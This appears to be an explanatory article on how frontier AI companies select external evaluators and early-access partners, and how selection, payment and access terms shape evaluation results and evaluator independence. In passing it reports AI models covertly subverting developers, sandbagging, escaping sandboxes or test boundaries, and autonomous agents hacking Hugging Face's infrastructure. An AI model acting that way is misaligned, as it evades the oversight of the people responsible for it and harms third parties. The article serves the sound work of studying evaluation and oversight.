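# How external evaluators and early-access partners for frontier AI are chosen, and how the choice affects the results

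## What external evaluators and early-access partners do

Companies that develop the most capable AI models usually let some outsiders use a new model before the public can. External evaluators test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, or review what the company says about its safety. Early-access partners use the model on their own software, legal files or research. Until release, nobody else outside the company can check claims about the model, and the companies mostly decide who belongs to either group.

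*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside review of AI companies, defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A model that does not improve therefore eventually stops qualifying. In late 2026, frontier models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### Testing a model before release

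In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers give questions or tasks to a model that the public cannot yet use, and score the results. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers roughly the first year of testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes four techniques. The cheapest is an automated question set, where another AI model grades the answers against an expert-written rubric. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a longer task, such as breaking into a practice computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists test how far they can push the model towards a harmful goal. A human uplift study measures how much the model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine.

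The institute planned to run these in tiers: automated tests within days, a week or two of manual work if the quick results looked worrying, then several weeks of full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study. It called this an ideal end state, and actual testing can still fall well short of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute did not complete its agent evaluations when it examined how well overseers could monitor the model. The institute also noted there that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

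A test score means little until someone decides what score would matter. For example, OpenAI tested Astra on 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22.1% on them, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Astra scored 55.78%. It also crossed the threshold on two of three other tests of laboratory know-how, so OpenAI treated the model as having "High" biological capability, a category that calls for stronger safeguards.

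One of those crossings depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, well under the 80% threshold. But it had refused many of the questions, and a model trained to refuse can look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore also reports a score that counts refusals as successes, which was 90%. For the same reason, evaluators like to have a "helpful-only" version of a model, one not trained to refuse. SecureBio had such a version of Astra for its own tests.

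Results like these show the least a model can do, since better prompting or more time might bring out abilities that the testers missed. It is also hard to know whether a result holds outside the settings of the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. UK AISI thought the science was too immature for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

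The company publishes its results in a system card, a report that accompanies the release. Cards have grown very long: the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put one of Anthropic's at 319 pages. OpenAI's card for Astra covers, among much else:

- how often the model gives harmful help or makes factual errors
- how well it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round its training to refuse
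- whether it stays within its instructions
- what it can do in biology, hacking and AI research
- what safeguards surround it

Most of the tests in the card are OpenAI's own. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the same pattern at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The outside evaluators each get a section of a few paragraphs. Brundage and colleagues found that companies sometimes mention outside evaluators in their cards without naming them, and often omit the details of method. Cards can also change after they appear. OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores nineteen days after release because it had found a misconfigured test.

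### Three roles

An evaluator tests the model. For example, Irregular, a commercial security laboratory, tested how well Astra could find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier OpenAI model used for comparison, solved 34.

An auditor checks whether a company lives up to a claim or a rule. The clearest example will be in Illinois, where annual independent audits will check companies' compliance with the law from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of American frontier AI rules. California's lawmakers used "audit" in much the same sense in 2026. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* gives their definition as an assessment of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

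The nearest thing to an audit so far is probably a review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also describe standards for such work as being at an early stage, so the review was closer to a check on Anthropic's reasoning than a check against external standards.

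Everyday usage is looser. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord promising to work with an "external auditor or evaluator". According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no detailed technical standard for what an auditor must test, and the companies' own minimum standards for their safety controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. The new auditors may therefore have little to audit against at first, and much of the work they do as auditors will be evaluation.

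An early-access partner uses the model for its own work. Mozilla, for example, has used successive Claude models through 2026 to find security bugs in its Firefox browser. One of them is Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards, and which Anthropic offers mainly to organisations that apply and pass its checks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) includes a statement from Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's bug-finding figures. Mozilla learns a lot about the model from this work, but it is not trying to measure how dangerous the model is, and it doesn't have to report when the model was no use.

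One organisation can hold two roles. METR evaluates models and also reviews risk reports, which makes it something close to an auditor. The consulting firm Accenture is a more awkward case because its other role is commercial. In September 2026 Anthropic announced Accenture as an embedded evaluator, whose staff will work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. NPR reports that Accenture already had a business relationship with Anthropic, to promote the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies. The same month, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

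### Who the evaluators are

Andrew Freedman, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. They fall into three main kinds.

Non-profit research groups such as METR and SecureBio bring their own questions and methods. METR, for instance, has built task sets that measure how far a model can carry out AI research by itself. Commercial firms such as Irregular and Gray Swan bring specialist staff and attack tools that they maintain, mostly in computer security. Government institutes, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, bring knowledge of national-security threats that a company may not have and sometimes could not lawfully see.

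Companies also use external evaluators for different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier developers, distinguishes between confirming the company's own tests, testing for the same risk by different methods, and supplying expertise the company lacks. The four embedded evaluators that OpenAI announced in November 2026 appear to cover all three, based on the description in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether a model does what its developers intend). Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire will help debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.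 "Independently assessed" in an announcement could refer to any of these jobs, so it helps to know which one the assessor was doing.

### Where selection enters

The public result depends on the choices people make at each stage of this work as well as on the model. Selection can happen at five points.

1. Which evaluator the company picks. OpenAI chose its four embedded evaluators, and the White House accord names no auditors, so each company will hire its own.
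2. What the evaluator may examine. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes a list of OpenAI employees with prior approval to talk to Apollo's staff. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation turns to substance.
3. Which findings the evaluator or the company publishes. Under terms that thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from Apollo, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
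4. Which partners the company admits. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders access to restricted models, had about 50 organisations at first and roughly 200 by June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Two hundred is still a tiny share of the organisations with software to defend.
5. Which people or tasks inside a partner count towards the result. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI quotes Harvey, a legal software company, on the model's "significant quality improvement" in complex legal tasks. The quotation does not mention how many tasks Harvey tried, who tried them, or how the simpler work went.

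A company can choose its evaluators and early-access partners in good faith. It has good reason to give a powerful hacking tool to experienced defenders first, and to hire the evaluator who knows most about viruses. But these choices affect what the evaluators and partners find, and people who ignore that can misinterpret the results.

The programme effect is the difference between an organisation's results with access to the model and what they would have been without it. The selection effect is the part of an observed result that comes from who or what somebody chose, rather than from what they set out to measure. For example, a running club that admits only people who can already run ten kilometres will record good race times even if its training has no effect.

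Mozilla's doubling could well reflect a real improvement in the model, since the same organisation used both versions. We can infer much less from it about a software project with no security engineers and no year of practice with Claude. The "without access" part of the definition is hard to measure, because nobody can observe how an organisation that had access would have done without it. One way to cope is to ask participants, as in an exercise with expert teams reported in Anthropic's November 2026 system card. In results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said that they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. They may be right, but the figure is based on their beliefs just after using the model, not on observing them work without it.

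## How AI companies choose their evaluators

An AI company that wants outside testing first has to decide what to test, and that decision largely determines who will do the testing. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required such testing, so a company can also decide to have none. No company seems to have published a full account of how it picks its evaluators, but company posts, a few contract excerpts and evaluators' disclosures give a fairly consistent picture of the steps.

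### From a risk to a signed agreement

An AI company first identifies the risk it wants assessed. In September 2026 OpenAI listed four kinds of outside assessment, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Assessors might examine its safety cases (written arguments that a model is safe enough to train, use or release), its most important safeguards, a model's dangerous capabilities, or a serious incident in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. These jobs suit different evaluators. SecureBio, for example, is an obvious choice for questions about viruses but an unlikely one for investigating a rogue coding agent.

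Next the company looks for groups with the necessary skills, and there are few. In a mid-2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), and the American and British government institutes. The Future of Life Institute's list of GPT-5's outside testers, from later that year, included all five and four others. The government institutes also need the company's consent, because they work under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI describes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

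A testing group may receive a model with its safeguards removed, so the company also has to judge whether the group can keep it secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company requires strict security for this kind of access but doesn't list the checks. Attackers have already targeted one evaluator, METR, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic gives METR's staff company hardware and office space, which avoids part of the problem.

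The evaluator then signs a confidentiality agreement. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the evaluator's own work product, the outputs of unreleased models, and the terms of the contract. The evaluator may use its work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval before publishing it. Because the terms are confidential, evaluators can't easily compare offers. OpenAI offers to pay every outside evaluator, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result.

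Finally, the two sides agree on a scope, and the evaluators have some influence over it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposed that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims, and Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI takes this approach. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but OpenAI offered a narrower scope, as it acknowledged in a footnote. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI also approves each member of an evaluator's team in many cases.

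The steps don't always come in this order. In September 2026, Anthropic announced Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator while still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

### Which criteria are public

The criteria that AI companies publish for choosing evaluators are brief. OpenAI's principles for outside assessment mention the evaluator's competence and independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic asks that evaluators have suitable skills and be independent of the developer, which rules out those who hold its shares or receive its funding, for example. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it chooses evaluators for their expertise in the subject.

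Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent evaluators who have academic or professional expertise in the relevant field and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. A company may go without an independent evaluator if it can prove that its model is about as safe as an existing one, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The company itself conducts the search and chooses the evaluator.

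Most serious candidates could meet criteria this broad, so companies probably choose among them on grounds that outsiders can't see. The companies do not seem to have published which candidates they considered or rejected, how they weigh skill against security, or what would make them stop using an evaluator.

### The early pilots

AI companies chose evaluators informally from the start. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Anthropic let the same team test Claude. ARC Evals could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never had the version released to the public, which had improvements relevant to the team's tests, such as the ability to handle longer texts. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgement of the model's dangerous abilities would require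 ARC Evals to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

The team became a separate non-profit and took the name METR in December 2023. Its standing as an evaluator began partly with its work on GPT-4 and Claude, which METR itself did not consider a proper evaluation. METR told people who thought of it as the companies' auditor that it had not audited either model, and described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release.

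In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would draw on independent domain experts when testing major new models. The text of the promise, in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, leaves the choice of experts to the companies. A year later Anthropic invited any interested outside group to apply for money to build new tests. It said demand for good safety evaluations exceeded supply, according to *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. By contrast, the companies had already picked the evaluators when they announced their embedded programmes in 2026.

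### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

By November 2025, OpenAI was dividing its work with outsiders into independent evaluations, methodology reviews and what it calls subject-matter expert probing. These categories matter for selection because each requires different things from the outsider.

In an independent evaluation, a team applies its own methods to an unreleased model and reaches its own conclusion about a risk. For GPT-5, these teams tested long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning, hacking, and scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Biology and hacking testers had versions with and without safeguards. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, because a model that underperforms on purpose may show signs of this there. A team needs its own test sets and engineers to do an independent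 evaluation well.

Expert probing requires much less from an organisation and more from individuals. For both GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a helpful-only model and let them make up their own biological scenarios from start to finish. The specialists then scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves, using their informed judgement rather than observing novices at work.

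In a methodology review, outsiders critique experiments the company ran. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and alter. A malicious user might be able to retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI tried to do this itself and shared its methods and results with outside assessors over several weeks.

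OpenAI's reason was that few groups outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise for experiments of this size, so an independent attempt would probably have revealed little about the worst case. This is a good argument, because if an outside team with far less computing power had failed to make the model dangerous, the result would have been falsely reassuring. But reviewers start from the experiments that the company decided to run, so they are more likely to find a flaw in those experiments than an attack that nobody tried.

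In this case the reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others, and METR published its own summary of the exchange. Readers can therefore check one account against the other, which is rare in this field.

### The embedded programmes of late 2026

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to let evaluators work inside them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

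Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. According to Reuters, those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported in October that METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face, a recent victim of another company's agents.

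The approval rule for the lowest tier came out of a few tense weeks of talks. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while they learn how Anthropic's models work and establish a working relationship with the company.

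New evaluators are in effect on probation, but previous work with Anthropic doesn't guarantee a higher tier. SecureBio is in the lowest tier even though it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic says it will consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review. That prospect gives an evaluator a reason to want the review to go smoothly, even if nobody at Anthropic hints at it.

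OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares both companies' choices, using details from Reuters and from the announcements that thezvi quotes.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, top tier |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 risk report | Lowest tier |
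| Faculty | Anthropic | Planned: model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Still at an early stage in October |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, two reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement |
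| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo has the most precise remit, which is to test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that overseers could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI would find it hard to dismiss a finding against any of these claims, because it agreed in advance that they are worth checking. Goodfire's work is harder to classify. It looks to thezvi much like contract work for OpenAI, and a company that hires help with debugging is not obviously submitting to an evaluation.

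Few critics have objected to OpenAI's choice of evaluators. Even thezvi, who thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise, calls the four good picks. The sharper complaint is that none of them will mainly check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least alignment, the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, and the security controls and permissions that limit those agents. OpenAI's programme covers the first two, but none of the four remits focuses on security controls, which may be another gap.

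Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, wrote in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An evaluator with a fixed job can do it very well without ever examining what matters. In response to the general criticism, OpenAI noted that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

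### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other large American developers. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what companies had disclosed about outside testing of their leading models. Google DeepMind had civil society groups and commercial firms test Gemini 2.5 Pro and paid them for their time, but did not name them. The testers chose their own methods, and DeepMind's staff then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI said it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but also did not name the testers, so outsiders can't judge whether either company chose its evaluators well. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

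In 2026, METR tested internal models at Google and Meta, as well as at Anthropic and OpenAI, for its first Frontier Risk Report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) also signed the White House accord, which includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models inside cryptographically secure environments. Presumably, the aim is that the company cannot see the tester's questions and the tester cannot see the company's secrets. If this works at scale, a company would have less need to restrict testing to groups it already trusts. It would do little for embedded evaluators, whose job is to see inside the company.

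### The case for letting companies choose

Companies have real reasons to want control over who evaluates their models, the first being that qualified evaluators are scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and that people with expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. An agency looking for qualified evaluators with no ties to the companies might find almost none. Companies also know better than most outsiders which teams can run a hard test on an unfamiliar model without spending half their time on setup.

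Security is a stronger reason for companies to choose their own evaluators than it was a year ago. In August, OpenAI (2026) described incidents at two outside testing partners in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of the test. The testers had been measuring hacking ability, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and their controls had not kept up with the model's abilities. A careless evaluator can now cause the kind of harm it was supposed to warn about. However, OpenAI already worked with these partners, so the incidents are also evidence that a company's own choice does not guarantee safe testers.

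According to Reuters, the companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, and the talks have covered having employees watch the evaluators work and banning evaluators from being embedded at two labs at once. The ban would shrink an already small field. If it applied to whole organisations rather than to individuals, METR could not keep both of its roles in the table.

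Speed also matters because testers often get less than two weeks' notice of a release. A group with a signed contract and a working setup can start at once, while a newcomer would spend much of that time on paperwork. OpenAI took about two months to get from Altman's promise to signed agreements, even with evaluators it knew well.

An obvious objection is that the company being evaluated chooses its own evaluator. It also decides what question the evaluator will study, sometimes approves the staff, and can decline to renew the arrangement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says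 so.

The companies' reasons only partly answer the objection. Most of them are reasons to require skill, security and discretion from any evaluator, and an outside body could require the same things. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, but regulators assign those inspectors. Concern about trade secrets is a stronger reason, because a company may have a legitimate objection to a particular person. That would justify a veto with stated reasons, but not sole control over the choice. The argument from speed would weaken if evaluators could get security clearance and standard contracts in advance.

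Scarcity is the hardest of these arguments to assess because the companies partly control it. Teams learn to test frontier models by testing them, and they need a company's permission to test unreleased ones. METR staff have argued that companies' reluctance to share access and information is a bigger constraint than METR's own capacity or expertise. If they are right, letting companies choose their evaluators contributes to the shortage that companies cite to justify the practice. Anthropic's lowest tier might ease the shortage by giving newer groups a chance to gain experience, if some of them eventually move to higher tiers.

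### Skill, trust or leniency

AI companies repeatedly use the same few evaluators. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems, and at least three of OpenAI's. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic and GPT-5 for OpenAI before becoming an embedded evaluator.

One reason a company may choose the same evaluator again is skill. METR and SecureBio built some of the tests that OpenAI uses as reference points, and it would be strange to leave out the people who understand those tests best. Another is trust, because the company has already seen the evaluator keep secrets and handle a dangerous model safely. Anthropic openly rewards a good working relationship in its approval rule for new firms. Companies may also go back to lenient evaluators, whose reports do them little damage.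 All three reasons can apply to the same evaluator, so repeat selection alone doesn't show which one explains the choice.

METR's record is some evidence against the simplest version of the claim that AI companies favor lenient evaluators, which is that they drop any evaluator who finds fault with their systems. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. By October, Anthropic had given METR more access than it had given any other evaluator.

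But METR is a special case because it is the best-known group in the field, and a company that dropped it after a bad review would face awkward questions from journalists. A small firm that wrote a harsh report might not hear from the company again, and no one outside would know. A company could also welcome a list of security flaws, which it can fix, while avoiding evaluators who want to investigate its conduct.

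Leniency can also begin with the evaluators. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident for OpenAI and stood by their findings. According to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Concern for the whole field's future access is a respectable motive, but it would soften a report in much the same way as self-interest.

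Separating the three explanations would take information the companies hold: which groups they approached or turned away, why each engagement ended, and whether evaluators who wrote harsh reports got less work afterwards. It would also help if two evaluators examined the same question separately, with one chosen by someone other than the company. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ. OpenAI has embedded several, but their remits overlap too little to compare their findings well. If METR's report on the large training run is mild, readers will have no second report on that run to compare it with.

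## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator is independent of an AI company to the extent that the company can neither change its findings nor make it suffer for them. Nobody who tests unreleased models fully meets that definition today, because they all need the company's permission to do the work. So it is more useful to ask in which respects an evaluator is independent. The ties that matter fall under seven headings:

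- Ownership: who holds shares in the evaluator or governs it, including the company's competitors.
- Payment: what the evaluator receives from the company, whether the amount depends on the findings, and how much of its income this makes up.
- Other business: what else the evaluator, or its parent firm, sells to the company or alongside it.
- Staff ties: past, present and possible future jobs, shareholdings, family and friends.
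- Control of methods: who decides what to test and how.
- Control of conclusions: who has the last word on what the report says and whether it appears.
- Dependence on future access: what the evaluator would lose if the company did not invite it back.

An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. A tenured professor who takes no money from the industry might be married to the company's head of research. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems' safeguards, gives developers little financial hold over its findings. Under the policies it publishes in *We are committed to transparency*, it can get no more than 10% of its income from for-profit AI developers, and it charges them market rates where practical so that its donors don't subsidise them. But it also signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, so the public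 may never see the findings.

SecureBio asks some for-profit developers to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others. It says in its published principles that it keeps a private set of questions that no developer sees, and that it gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train a model on the questions the model failed. It also says that developers have no authority to redact unfavourable results. However, its current review for Anthropic is in the tier where Anthropic must approve publication, which is in tension with that principle.

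### What AEF-1 and the open letter require

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the closest thing the field has to common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and a checklist. Evaluators apply it to themselves by answering the checklist's questions and publishing the answers with their reports.

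AEF-1 forbids only a few ties. The company under test must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*), and its payments must not depend on the results. Most other ties are allowed, but the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers particular conflicts, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the company or a direct competitor.

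An evaluator with many ties could therefore comply with AEF-1 by listing them all. This is defensible in a minimum standard, but readers of an AEF-1-compliant report still have to read the disclosures before deciding how far to trust the report.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 covers only embedded evaluators, and it is stricter about ownership and other business. The table compares the two.

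| Part of independence | AEF-1 | The open letter |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No control by the company under test; disclosure of competitors' stakes | No ownership or governance by frontier AI companies |
| Payment | Must not depend on results; disclosure of financial dependence | Must not depend on findings |
| Other business | Disclosure, as a potential conflict | None that is significant |
| Staff ties | Disclosure, with a question about current jobs | Disclosure and mitigation |
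| Methods | The evaluator decides | No retaliation for reasonable choices |
| Conclusions | The evaluator controls the analysis and the write-up | Full editorial control |
| Future access | No remedy, according to Bak-Coleman | No retaliation for unflattering findings, and secure funding |

The letter is stricter but also vaguer. It gives no figure for "significant" business and doesn't specify whether a small shareholding counts as ownership. Its signatories call the list incomplete and want conditions like these standardised and enforced. Both documents are voluntary for now, and evaluators had a large part in both. SecureBio helped develop AEF-1, and staff from Transluce, METR and SecureBio signed the letter in a personal capacity. Evaluators know the work well, but the rules they propose would also apply to them.

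### Accenture, METR and OpenAI's offer to pay

Accenture has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools, and its AI arm, Faculty, is also Anthropic's embedded evaluator. The deal therefore appears to fail the letter's test on other business. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the potential conflict. Outsiders also can't tell from the releases whether the partnership is big enough to be "significant". AEF-1 would probably allow the same arrangement if Faculty disclosed it, since a sales partnership doesn't give Anthropic control of Accenture.

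In Accenture's favour, the partnership is with a different part of Anthropic, and Faculty's evaluators may have nothing to do with sales. But Accenture is still Faculty's parent firm, and it could lose more from angering a client than it earns from the evaluation. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the best-known precedent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and it ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Nothing suggests that Accenture would do the same, but it has the same kind of incentive.

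According to its own account of its funding, METR relies on donations, has never accepted money from AI companies, and cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it accepts large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew this access, more than one project would suffer.

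In a report that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that its free use of AI models and its work with unreleased ones give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR is therefore strongly independent in terms of payment, if only money counts as payment, but much less independent in terms of staff ties and future access.

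Free use of a company's models is still valuable, and the company can withdraw it. METR could replace some of it by using donations to pay for access to public models, but donations can't buy access to unreleased models. Companies therefore have more leverage over METR through access to unreleased models than through free use.

METR's published work offers some evidence of how much free access influences an evaluator. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing of questions made it weak evidence about the overall risk. Free access clearly did not lead METR to agree on the main point. It could still affect smaller matters of tone and emphasis,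 as METR and Redwood Research acknowledged about their Hugging Face report.

OpenAI's standing offer of payment falls between these cases. It goes to every outside evaluator regardless of their findings, so accepting it doesn't clearly mark an evaluator as a favourite. The size of the payment matters more. An evaluator can easily do without a fee that covers 2% of its budget, but it relies on one that covers half to pay salaries, and knows this when writing its report. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the budget the fee covers, because the contracts are confidential.

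The field has not agreed on who should pay instead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the problem, "as always, is money", and that evaluators need a viable business model.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The most detailed criticism of these rules comes from the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman. On 28 November, he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the forum's members have so many links to the AI industry, through donors and former employees, that the public has little reason to see them as independent. People involved in the forum referred him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second post on 3 December, which the forum does not seem to have answered publicly yet.

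Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages without drawing on the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the equivalent policy for medical journals is about one page. He gives an invented example. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in the checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

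AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts would clearly cover all of this, if the evaluator were honest and thought to mention it. The dispute is over whether that duty works without a specific question to prompt disclosure, and the evidence from real cases is mixed.

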